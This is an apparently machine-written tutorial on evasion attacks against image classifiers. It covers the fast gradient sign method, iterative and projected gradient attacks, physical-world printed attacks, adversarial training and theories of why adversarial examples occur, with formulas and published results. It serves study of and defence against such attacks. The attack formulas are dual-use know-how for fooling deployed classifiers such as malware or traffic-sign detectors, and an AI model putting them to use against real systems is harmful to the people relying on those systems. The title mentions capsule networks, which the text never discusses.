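# Gradient-Sign and Saliency-Based Evasion Attacks on Image Classifiers, and Their Use Against Capsule Networks

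## What an evasion attack is and how it is measured

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. In image classification, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labelled as a panda, and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, converted to GoogLeNet's scale. The new picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon "with high confidence" (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

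The classifier receives the altered image x + δ, called an adversarial example, where x is the original image and δ is the change, called the perturbation. Gradient-sign attacks, such as the one on the panda, change every pixel slightly, while saliency-map attacks change a few pixels by a large amount. Researchers first used both kinds of attack on ordinary neural networks and later on capsule networks, whose internal units represent parts and objects.

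Evasion attacks can reveal rare failures as well as test security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion trials from one that never fails, because a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

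### From pixels to the input gradient

A greyscale image of h by w pixels is a list, or vector, of h × w numbers, each between 0 and 1. For example, a 28 by 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit is a vector of 784 numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

A classifier is a function that takes this vector and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability. The loss, L(x, y), measures how wrong the output is when the correct class is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

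Training differentiates this loss with respect to each of the model's weights, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to each pixel. The result is the input gradient, which has one entry per pixel giving the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel brightens. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure used in training, also computes the input gradient if it is continued one step further back, to the pixels.

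Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, wrote this out for a small network with two classes and one hidden layer. Let g be the network's output (between 0 and 1), hₖ the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ the weight from pixel i to that unit, and wₖ the weight from the unit to the output. Then

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

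Each route from pixel i to the output contributes the product of the two weights along it, scaled by how responsive the hidden unit currently is. The factor in front equals 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999, so a very confident network has almost no slope to follow, even if misclassified inputs lie close by. Biggio and colleagues met this problem with a malware detector, where plain gradient descent stalled after a few steps on most of the malicious files. This is an early case of what later authors call gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to an attacker although the model remains vulnerable.

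### The attacker's problem

Attackers pose the task in two ways. One fixes a budget ε and looks for the most damage within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

The other insists on a wrong label and looks for the cheapest way to get it:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the label of x + δ differing from y, with the same limits on the pixels.

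Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, in whichever measure the attacker chooses. The first form gives a yes-or-no result for each image at a given ε, and the second gives a distance for each image that can be averaged over a test set. Carlini and colleagues note that both problems are usually too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. Every practical attack is therefore an approximate search, and it can fail on an image even when a harmful perturbation exists.

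Careful researchers state their threat model, which covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, before running the search. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t, so the attacker usually lowers L(x + δ, t) instead of raising L(x + δ, y). The choice of t affects the result, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports targeted attacks for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Carlini and colleagues found that trying every wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, even though an untargeted attack is in principle easier because it accepts more outcomes. This can happen because lowering the correct class's score and raising another class's score are different searches.

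A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker either sees only the model's outputs (the scores or just the final label) or crafts images against a substitute model and hopes they fool the real one too. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging a defence with white-box attacks, on the old security principle that a designer should not count on keeping the method secret. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

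### Three ways to size a perturbation

Most work on images measures the size of a change in one of three ways. The L∞ size is the largest change to any pixel. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L0 size is the number of pixels that changed.

For example, an attack might add the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) to an image of four grey pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90). The L∞ size is the largest change to any pixel, 0.04. The L2 size is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = √0.0025 = 0.05. The L0 size is the number of pixels changed, 2.

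Now suppose that the attacker's only limit is an L∞ size of 0.04. The attacker can then change the last two pixels by 0.04 as well without increasing the L∞ size. For the resulting perturbation, (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04), the L2 size rises to 0.08 and the L0 size to 4. Gradient-sign attacks suit this limit because they change every pixel by the full amount allowed. Under an L0 limit of 1, the attacker may change only one pixel, but by as much as the scale permits, say from 0.20 to 1.00. The attacker therefore needs to know which pixel matters most, and can use a saliency map, which scores pixels by their influence, to find it. The L2 measure falls between the two and gives large changes more than proportional weight. It suits attacks that search for the smallest overall change because it varies smoothly as the pixels vary.

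Attack sizes under different measures are not directly comparable. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, a common L∞ limit, gives an L2 size of about 1.74, whereas a common L2 limit for the same images is 0.5. None of the three measures matches human vision especially well, as Carlini and Wagner concede. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a very large L2 size with no visible change. Researchers keep the measures because they are exact, and because a model that fails under such narrow limits will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

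### What a success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies or, for a targeted attack, assigns to the target class. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The two often do not sum to 100%. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those. Robust accuracy is 40%. The success rate is 50% if the researcher attacks only the 800 correctly classified images, and 60% if the count covers all 1,000, because the 200 images misclassified before the attack also count as successes.

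*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses 10,000 test images and three models trained to resist attack. The models correctly classify 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 of the images before any attack. A success rate computed only on correctly classified images therefore has a different denominator for each model and covers a somewhat different set of images.

An attack's success rate also means little without the bound on δ. With no bound, any working attack should reach 100%, since it can replace the image with one from another class. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a lower rate from an unbounded attack as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. Even a finite bound can be too large for the task to be meaningful. An L∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

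Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, should be reported with both figures. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is unaffected by perturbation, but it is right only a tenth of the time on ten equally common classes. Serious models also trade clean accuracy for robustness, though less severely. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 models trained to resist attack on small colour photographs, at an L∞ limit of 8/255. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Results at a single limit can also mislead, because the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may lose accuracy fastest as the attack gets stronger. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) therefore recommends plotting accuracy against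 attack strength.

All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds, as stated in *RobustBench* (2020), the benchmark from which Bunzel took the models. A better attack can only lower them. For the same reason, a study that runs several attacks should count an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

### The image sets

Six public datasets supply nearly all the test images in this line of research.

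| Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers in Google Street View, in colour | 10 |
| GTSRB | Colour photographs of German traffic signs | 43 |
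| ImageNet | Large colour photographs of many kinds of object; classifiers usually use a 1,000-class subset | 1,000 |

Perturbation bounds do not carry over from one dataset to another. MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, and people can often still read a digit when every pixel has changed by up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable, according to Carlini and colleagues. ImageNet results are also hard to compare because of the dataset's size. Yuan, He and colleagues observe in *Adversarial Examples* (2017) that most attack papers test on only part of it, so two success rates may be based on different images.

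### The 2013 discovery

People evaded spam filters long before they attacked image classifiers. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get spam past a linear filter. In 2013, two groups independently extended the research to gradient-based attacks and neural networks.

Biggio and colleagues changed a sample in small steps down the gradient of the classifier's score, moving it back whenever it exceeded a maximum distance from the original. On MNIST, they made a linear classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. Their main test used malicious PDF files, which an attacker can easily add material to but cannot safely remove it from. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a file past a linear detector. The attack worked nearly as well when the attackers had no access to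 the detector's weights and trained a substitute on only 100 files.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied the second form of the problem, finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label, in deep image classifiers. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet model, labelled a series of barely altered photographs "ostrich". In one comparison on MNIST, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while far smaller perturbations fitted to the model reduced it to 0%. Some of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, with the share ranging from 2% to 87% across pairs of models.

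Their method was slow. They replaced the strict requirement of a wrong label with a weighted sum, c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), and minimised it with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses past gradients to estimate how the function curves. The right weight c isn't known in advance, so they had to repeat the minimisation with different values of c for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that this much computation had made it impractical to train a network on large numbers of such images. Their own attack, which produced the panda example, needs only one gradient per image.

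## One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues named the attack behind the panda example the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They derived it from a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, then applied the result to deep networks.

### The best change to a weighted sum

Let the score be w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with one weight per pixel, and suppose that a higher score favours the wrong class. Adding δ to the image changes the score by

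w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an L∞ bound, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise each term wᵢδᵢ separately. The largest value of each term is ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker reaches by brightening the pixel by ε if its weight is positive and darkening it by ε if negative. For the whole image, this gives δ = ε·sign(w), where the sign function returns +1, −1 or 0 for each entry. The score rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which equals ε·m·n if m is the mean size of the weights.

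So the shift grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than ε. Take a digit image of 784 pixels, with ε = 0.25 and weights that all have size 0.05. Each pixel adds 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 to the score, and together they add 9.8. If the score is the log-odds of the wrong class, that is enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to about 0.005. Now suppose that the attacker chooses between +ε and −ε at random for each pixel. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a shift with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The chosen perturbation therefore moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random one with the same L∞ size. (In practice it moves the score somewhat less if the attacker keeps pixels between 0 and 1, because a black pixel cannot get darker.)

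The sign appears in the formula only because of the L∞ bound. Under an L2 bound, the best perturbation is proportional to w itself, so pixels with larger weights change more.

### From a weighted sum to a network

A network's loss is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but close to the original image it behaves roughly like one:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(x, y)

Here ∇ₓL(x, y) is the input gradient. The attacker cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is a weighted sum with the gradient in place of w. The same reasoning then gives the FGSM perturbation:

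δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The formula uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel with almost no influence on the loss changes as much as the most influential one.

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the target class t, which reverses the sign of the step: δ = −ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t)). *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) often sets t to the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

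FGSM works well only if the gradient stays roughly constant over a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that it would, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. One common part is the ReLU, a hidden unit that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. FGSM needs no approximation for logistic regression, which converts a single weighted sum into a probability. The loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls, so the method finds the most damaging image within the bound. A logistic regression model trained to distinguish 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it, with ε = 0.25.

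### What the attack achieved in 2014

The perturbation changed GoogLeNet's classification of the panda photograph from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. This result is for a single photograph; Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates on smaller images.

| Model | Images | ε | Error on attacked images | Mean confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
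| Shallow softmax (one layer of weights) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Each hidden unit in a maxout network returns the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF (radial basis function) network is far less linear, because each of its units responds strongly only to images close to a stored point.

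People can still read the MNIST digits at ε = 0.25. The CIFAR-10 bound applies to images already rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with limits such as 8/255 on ordinary pixel values.

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues later found that FGSM produced an error rate of 63% to 69% on Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, for bounds from 2/255 to 32/255, so a sixteenfold increase in ε made little difference. If the loss had been linear over that range, the larger steps would have raised the error rate much more. The gradient at the original image evidently predicts the loss poorly further away, which is why later attacks recompute it after each of many small steps.

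### The origin of adversarial training

A fast attack made it practical to train on attacked images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of cheap training methods, calls the FGSM version the first adversarial training method. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing attacked images into the training set, using their slower attack. Goodfellow and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the loss on each original image and the loss on its attacked copy:

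λ·L(x, y) + (1 − λ)·L(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

They set λ to 0.5 and recomputed the attacked images throughout training, so the perturbations always matched the current weights. They did this partly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits, and the test error of a maxout network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network reached about 0.78%.

The effect on attacked digits was much greater. Error under FGSM dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's mean confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same L∞ size achieved almost nothing. Error on attacked images was 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel by exactly ε up or down, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε. Random changes mostly cancel in the weighted sum, so this training rarely gives the network a difficult image.

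The 17.9% figure comes from testing the network with the same method used to train it, so it doesn't measure how well the network resists an attacker who searches differently.

### How single-step training fails

Kurakin and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by training Inception v3 on batches in which half of the images carried a single-step perturbation towards the least likely class. At ε = 16/255, this network kept 73.9% accuracy under that attack, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. When they instead took many small steps towards the least likely class within the same bound, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%.

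In another experiment they trained and tested with FGSM itself, and the network was more accurate on attacked images (86% to 89%, depending on ε) than on clean ones (76.6%). They named the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label y to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image in such a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to recover y from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not need the correct label or that took many steps. They therefore advised against testing robustness with the original FGSM, and suggested replacing the correct label with the one the model predicts. Even the MNIST network from 2014 leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images, but nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

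During single-step training, a network can also suddenly lose nearly all resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting the single-step attack used in training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tested them with projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step attack. Plain FGSM training gave 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Starting each training perturbation from a random point within the bound raised robust accuracy to 44.01% and barely changed clean accuracy. Training this way took about 12 minutes, while PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy.

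The random start helps by varying the training perturbations. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε (unless its gradient is zero), so the network never trains on smaller or mixed changes. Wong and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell to 0.00% again when they doubled the step to 16/255, which pushes the perturbation back to the edge of the bound despite the random start.

Pan (2026) tracked the collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Robust accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, or one pass through the training images. More frequent measurements showed that the fall took only about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and so did accuracy under a weak three-step attack, which reached 86%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and the direction found by the ten-step attack, which is 1 for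 identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM was then producing harmless images, so the network was in effect training on clean data. This is an extreme case of gradient masking. Wiyatno and colleagues report that earlier research had already identified gradient masking as the main source of the apparent robustness from single-step training.

There are competing accounts of how the collapse begins. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) notes that FGSM depends on the loss being locally linear, and that a sudden increase in the loss's curvature makes the attack ineffective. Pan explains why training fails to reverse the change. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights altered the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so the loss did almost nothing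 to steer the optimiser back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the perturbation acting as the trigger pattern that the network learns to respond to. This is compatible with Pan's account, which concerns the path of the weights rather than what the network has learned to detect.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, review many remedies, including adaptive step sizes, better starting points, and penalties that keep the gradient similar at nearby points. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops, and saw no lasting collapse in any run. But the reset failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Detecting the drop also requires a many-step attack.

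### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that extreme non-linearity created rare pockets of misclassified images. Their evidence included the success of such a crude attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the logits changed almost linearly, and wrong labels filled a continuous stretch rather than scattered pockets. Their RBF network misclassified most attacked digits, but with a mean confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

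Linearity could also explain why different models make the same mistakes. If every network resembles the linear classifier that fits the same data, a perturbation aligned with one network's weights should also align with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network and tested the resulting images on a shallow softmax model and an RBF network. When the softmax model was also wrong, it chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. They acknowledged that linearity did not account for every shared mistake.

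In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the argument from dimension. The shift ε·m·n grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio between them stays constant. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version to tell 3s from 7s. Causing 99% of test digits to be misclassified took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Fifty times as many pixels therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage. However, the enlarged digits contained little new information, so the test shows that pixel count alone does not create vulnerability, but not what happens when the extra pixels carry detail of their own.

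They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Its images had random noise on the left half, while the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. An attacker could change its answer only by shifting the right half past grey towards the other colour, which a person would also see as a change of class. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. Catastrophic overfitting suggests that it is not necessary either, since the collapsed networks resist a linear step of size ε but still fail against other perturbations within the same bound. The linear account still explains well why FGSM works when it does.

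### The position of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin proposed that vulnerability depends on where the decision boundary lies relative to the data. Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes correctly within that part and still run very close to it, so a short step away from realistic images crosses the boundary.

For example, suppose each input has two measurements, a and b. In the training data, a is always 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and b is always 0. The rules "a > 0" and "a + 50b > 0" both classify every training example correctly. Under the second rule, however, changing b from 0 to −0.03 flips the answer for an input with a = 1, because the sum becomes −0.5. Training accuracy could not distinguish the safer rule from the other because b never varied in the data. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They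 proved that it can make a linear classifier arbitrarily vulnerable without reducing its accuracy, and found that stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated fits, reduced the tilting in practice.

This explains how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile, and why random noise rarely reaches the boundary, but the mathematics covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in deep networks. The account also attributes the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, but later experiments showed that many perturbations contain information useful for classifying new images.

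### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. A faint texture that helps identify cats in photographs would be one if an attacker could add it to a picture of a dog without anyone noticing.

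To test the idea, they took CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each one slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class t, and relabelled it as t. To a person, the new images looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When t was chosen at random, the network's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would misclassify the test photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

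These results are hard to explain if perturbations exploit only accidents of one network's training, since such accidents would not help a new network classify new photographs. They also suggest another reason why attacks transfer, which is that networks trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks transferred from the original network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose.

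Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example, and Crawford and colleagues estimated how many they do not explain. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and tested the successful images on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. A perturbation that uses real patterns in the data should affect all five networks. At ε = 3/255, 39.6% of the images had almost no effect on the other four, but at 8/255 the share fell to 0.2%. Training on images designed not to transfer gave test accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. Non-robust features therefore account for nearly all successful attacks on ordinary networks at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, but flaws specific to one network matter at smaller limits.

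Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They favour superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in small linear networks, including one that represented 90 classes in 30 dimensions. They calculated the best L2 perturbation from the overlaps, and it closely matched the perturbations that PGD found, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Their calculation maximises a weighted sum, as the derivation of FGSM does, and the overlaps explain why inputs unrelated to a class still carry weight in its score. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary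 cause of vulnerability.

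## Many small gradient-sign steps

FGSM computes the gradient once and applies it over the whole distance ε, although the gradient may change along the way. Iterative attacks move a short distance, compute the gradient again at the new image, and continue from there. Each round has four operations:

1. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ.
2. Replace every entry of the gradient with its sign.
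3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip every pixel, so that it stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.

In symbols:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Clipping sets any pixel that has passed a limit back to that limit. With ε = 0.03, for example, a pixel that starts at 0.98 can end anywhere from 0.95 to 1. The targeted version changes the step in the same way as targeted FGSM.

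Three attacks of this kind are in common use. The basic iterative method (BIM), which many papers call "I-FGSM", starts from the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point within the bound. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) starts from the original image and takes the sign of a running sum of gradients. Some papers set BIM's step size to ε/T, where T is the number of steps. T steps of that size add up to at most ε, so this version doesn't need to clip to the bound. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD does need to clip, because it starts away from the original image and its step size can be set freely.

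### A two-pixel example

Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and let the loss be a + b − 3ab. The gradient is (1 − 3b, 1 − 3a). At the original image, (0, 0), the loss is 0 and the gradient is (1, 1), so FGSM with a step of 1 moves to (1, 1). The loss there is −1, so the attack has improved the classifier's answer.

Steps of 0.25 do slightly better. The first step reaches (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is about 0.31 and both gradient entries are still positive. The second reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25 and both entries are negative, so the third step goes back to (0.25, 0.25). The attack then alternates between these two points forever. Smaller steps would only bring it closer to (1/3, 1/3), where the loss is 1/3, because the two pixels always have the same gradient and so move together.

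Starting from (0.5, 0.2) breaks the tie. The gradient there is (0.4, −0.5), so a rises and b falls. Five steps of 0.25, with clipping, lead to (1, −1), where the loss is 3, the maximum on the square. But a different start does not always help. From (0, 0.05), the same steps end in another two-point cycle, with losses of about 0.33 and 0.23. Careful evaluations therefore run PGD from several random starts and keep the worst result for each image.

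### BIM on screen and on paper

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced BIM in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They changed each pixel by 1/255 per step and used enough steps to reach the edge of the bound, such as 10 for ε = 8/255 and 20 for ε = 16/255. They attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

As in the later ImageNet tests, FGSM reduced accuracy about as much at 2/255 as at 32/255. Above 32/255, accuracy fell mostly because the perturbation made the pictures unrecognisable to people too. BIM caused more errors than FGSM at every bound below about 48/255, and its perturbations were harder to see. A targeted version, which steps towards the class the network considers least likely, made the network misclassify most images even at small bounds.

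In the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the attacks still work after the images are printed and photographed. They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically and classified them again. At ε = 16/255, accuracy on FGSM images was about 36% both before and after this process. Accuracy on BIM images rose from 28.4% to 49.0%, and on least-likely-class images from 1.0% to 60.0%. The least-likely-class attack was therefore the most effective on the digital images but the least effective on the photographs, probably because printing and photographing blur out fine perturbations more easily than coarse ones.

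When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence, photography undid 60.0% of the BIM attacks, compared with 40.4% for randomly chosen images. The same selection lowered the share for FGSM from 12.5% to 5.1%. Each figure comes from about 100 images, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the methods is large. Wiyatno and colleagues credit this study and one on adversarial spectacle frames with starting the discussion of physical-world attacks.

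### Random starts and cycles

The two-pixel example raises the possibility that gradient steps often stop far below the highest loss within the bound. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. For each image, the runs ended about as far apart as two random points within the bound, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers.

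Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that there could be isolated points with a much higher loss, which an attack that follows gradients would rarely find. The evidence also comes from a few networks whose gradients were informative, and later defences made gradients uninformative.

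PGD takes a lot of computation on robust models, because an attacker cannot tell in advance whether the attack will succeed on an image. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that evaluators have long recommended at least 1,000 steps per image. For the ImageNet test set, that takes as much computation as 100 passes through the training data. Their method saves steps by detecting cycles like the one in the two-pixel example. With a fixed step size, each image determines the next, so an attack that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same loop forever. Their program stores a short fingerprint (a hash) of every perturbation and stops when one recurs or when the label changes.

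This reduced the computation by up to 96%, depending on the model, and gave the same robust accuracy as the full run. Most of the cycles had two points and lay on the edge of the bound, where the gradient repeatedly pushes pixels outwards and clipping returns them. Doldo and colleagues saw no cycles in the interior, unlike in the two-pixel example, and suggest this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies near its surface. The method does not work with momentum, because an attack can then pass through the same image twice and leave in different directions.

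### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to train networks. They expressed the aim as a single formula, in which θ stands for the network's weights:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The attacker tries to maximize the loss inside the brackets, while the trainer tries to minimize the average of that worst-case loss. If this average were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could do much harm, no matter which attack found it. Earlier methods fit the same formula. FGSM training, for example, replaces the inner maximum with a one-step estimate.

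For each batch of images, training first uses PGD to search for perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbation δ as fixed during the second step because, at the worst perturbation, the gradient with respect to the weights also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. A ReLU network trained with PGD satisfies neither assumption, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

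Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and with ε = 8/255 and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, same number of steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Stronger PGD (MNIST: 100 steps, 20 starts; CIFAR-10: 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
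| PGD images made on a separately trained copy | 96.0% | 64.2% |

FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network of the same design from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy gradually as the attack improved, without the collapse seen after single-step training. Testing them with the same attack used in training still overstated their robustness by about 4 percentage points on both datasets.

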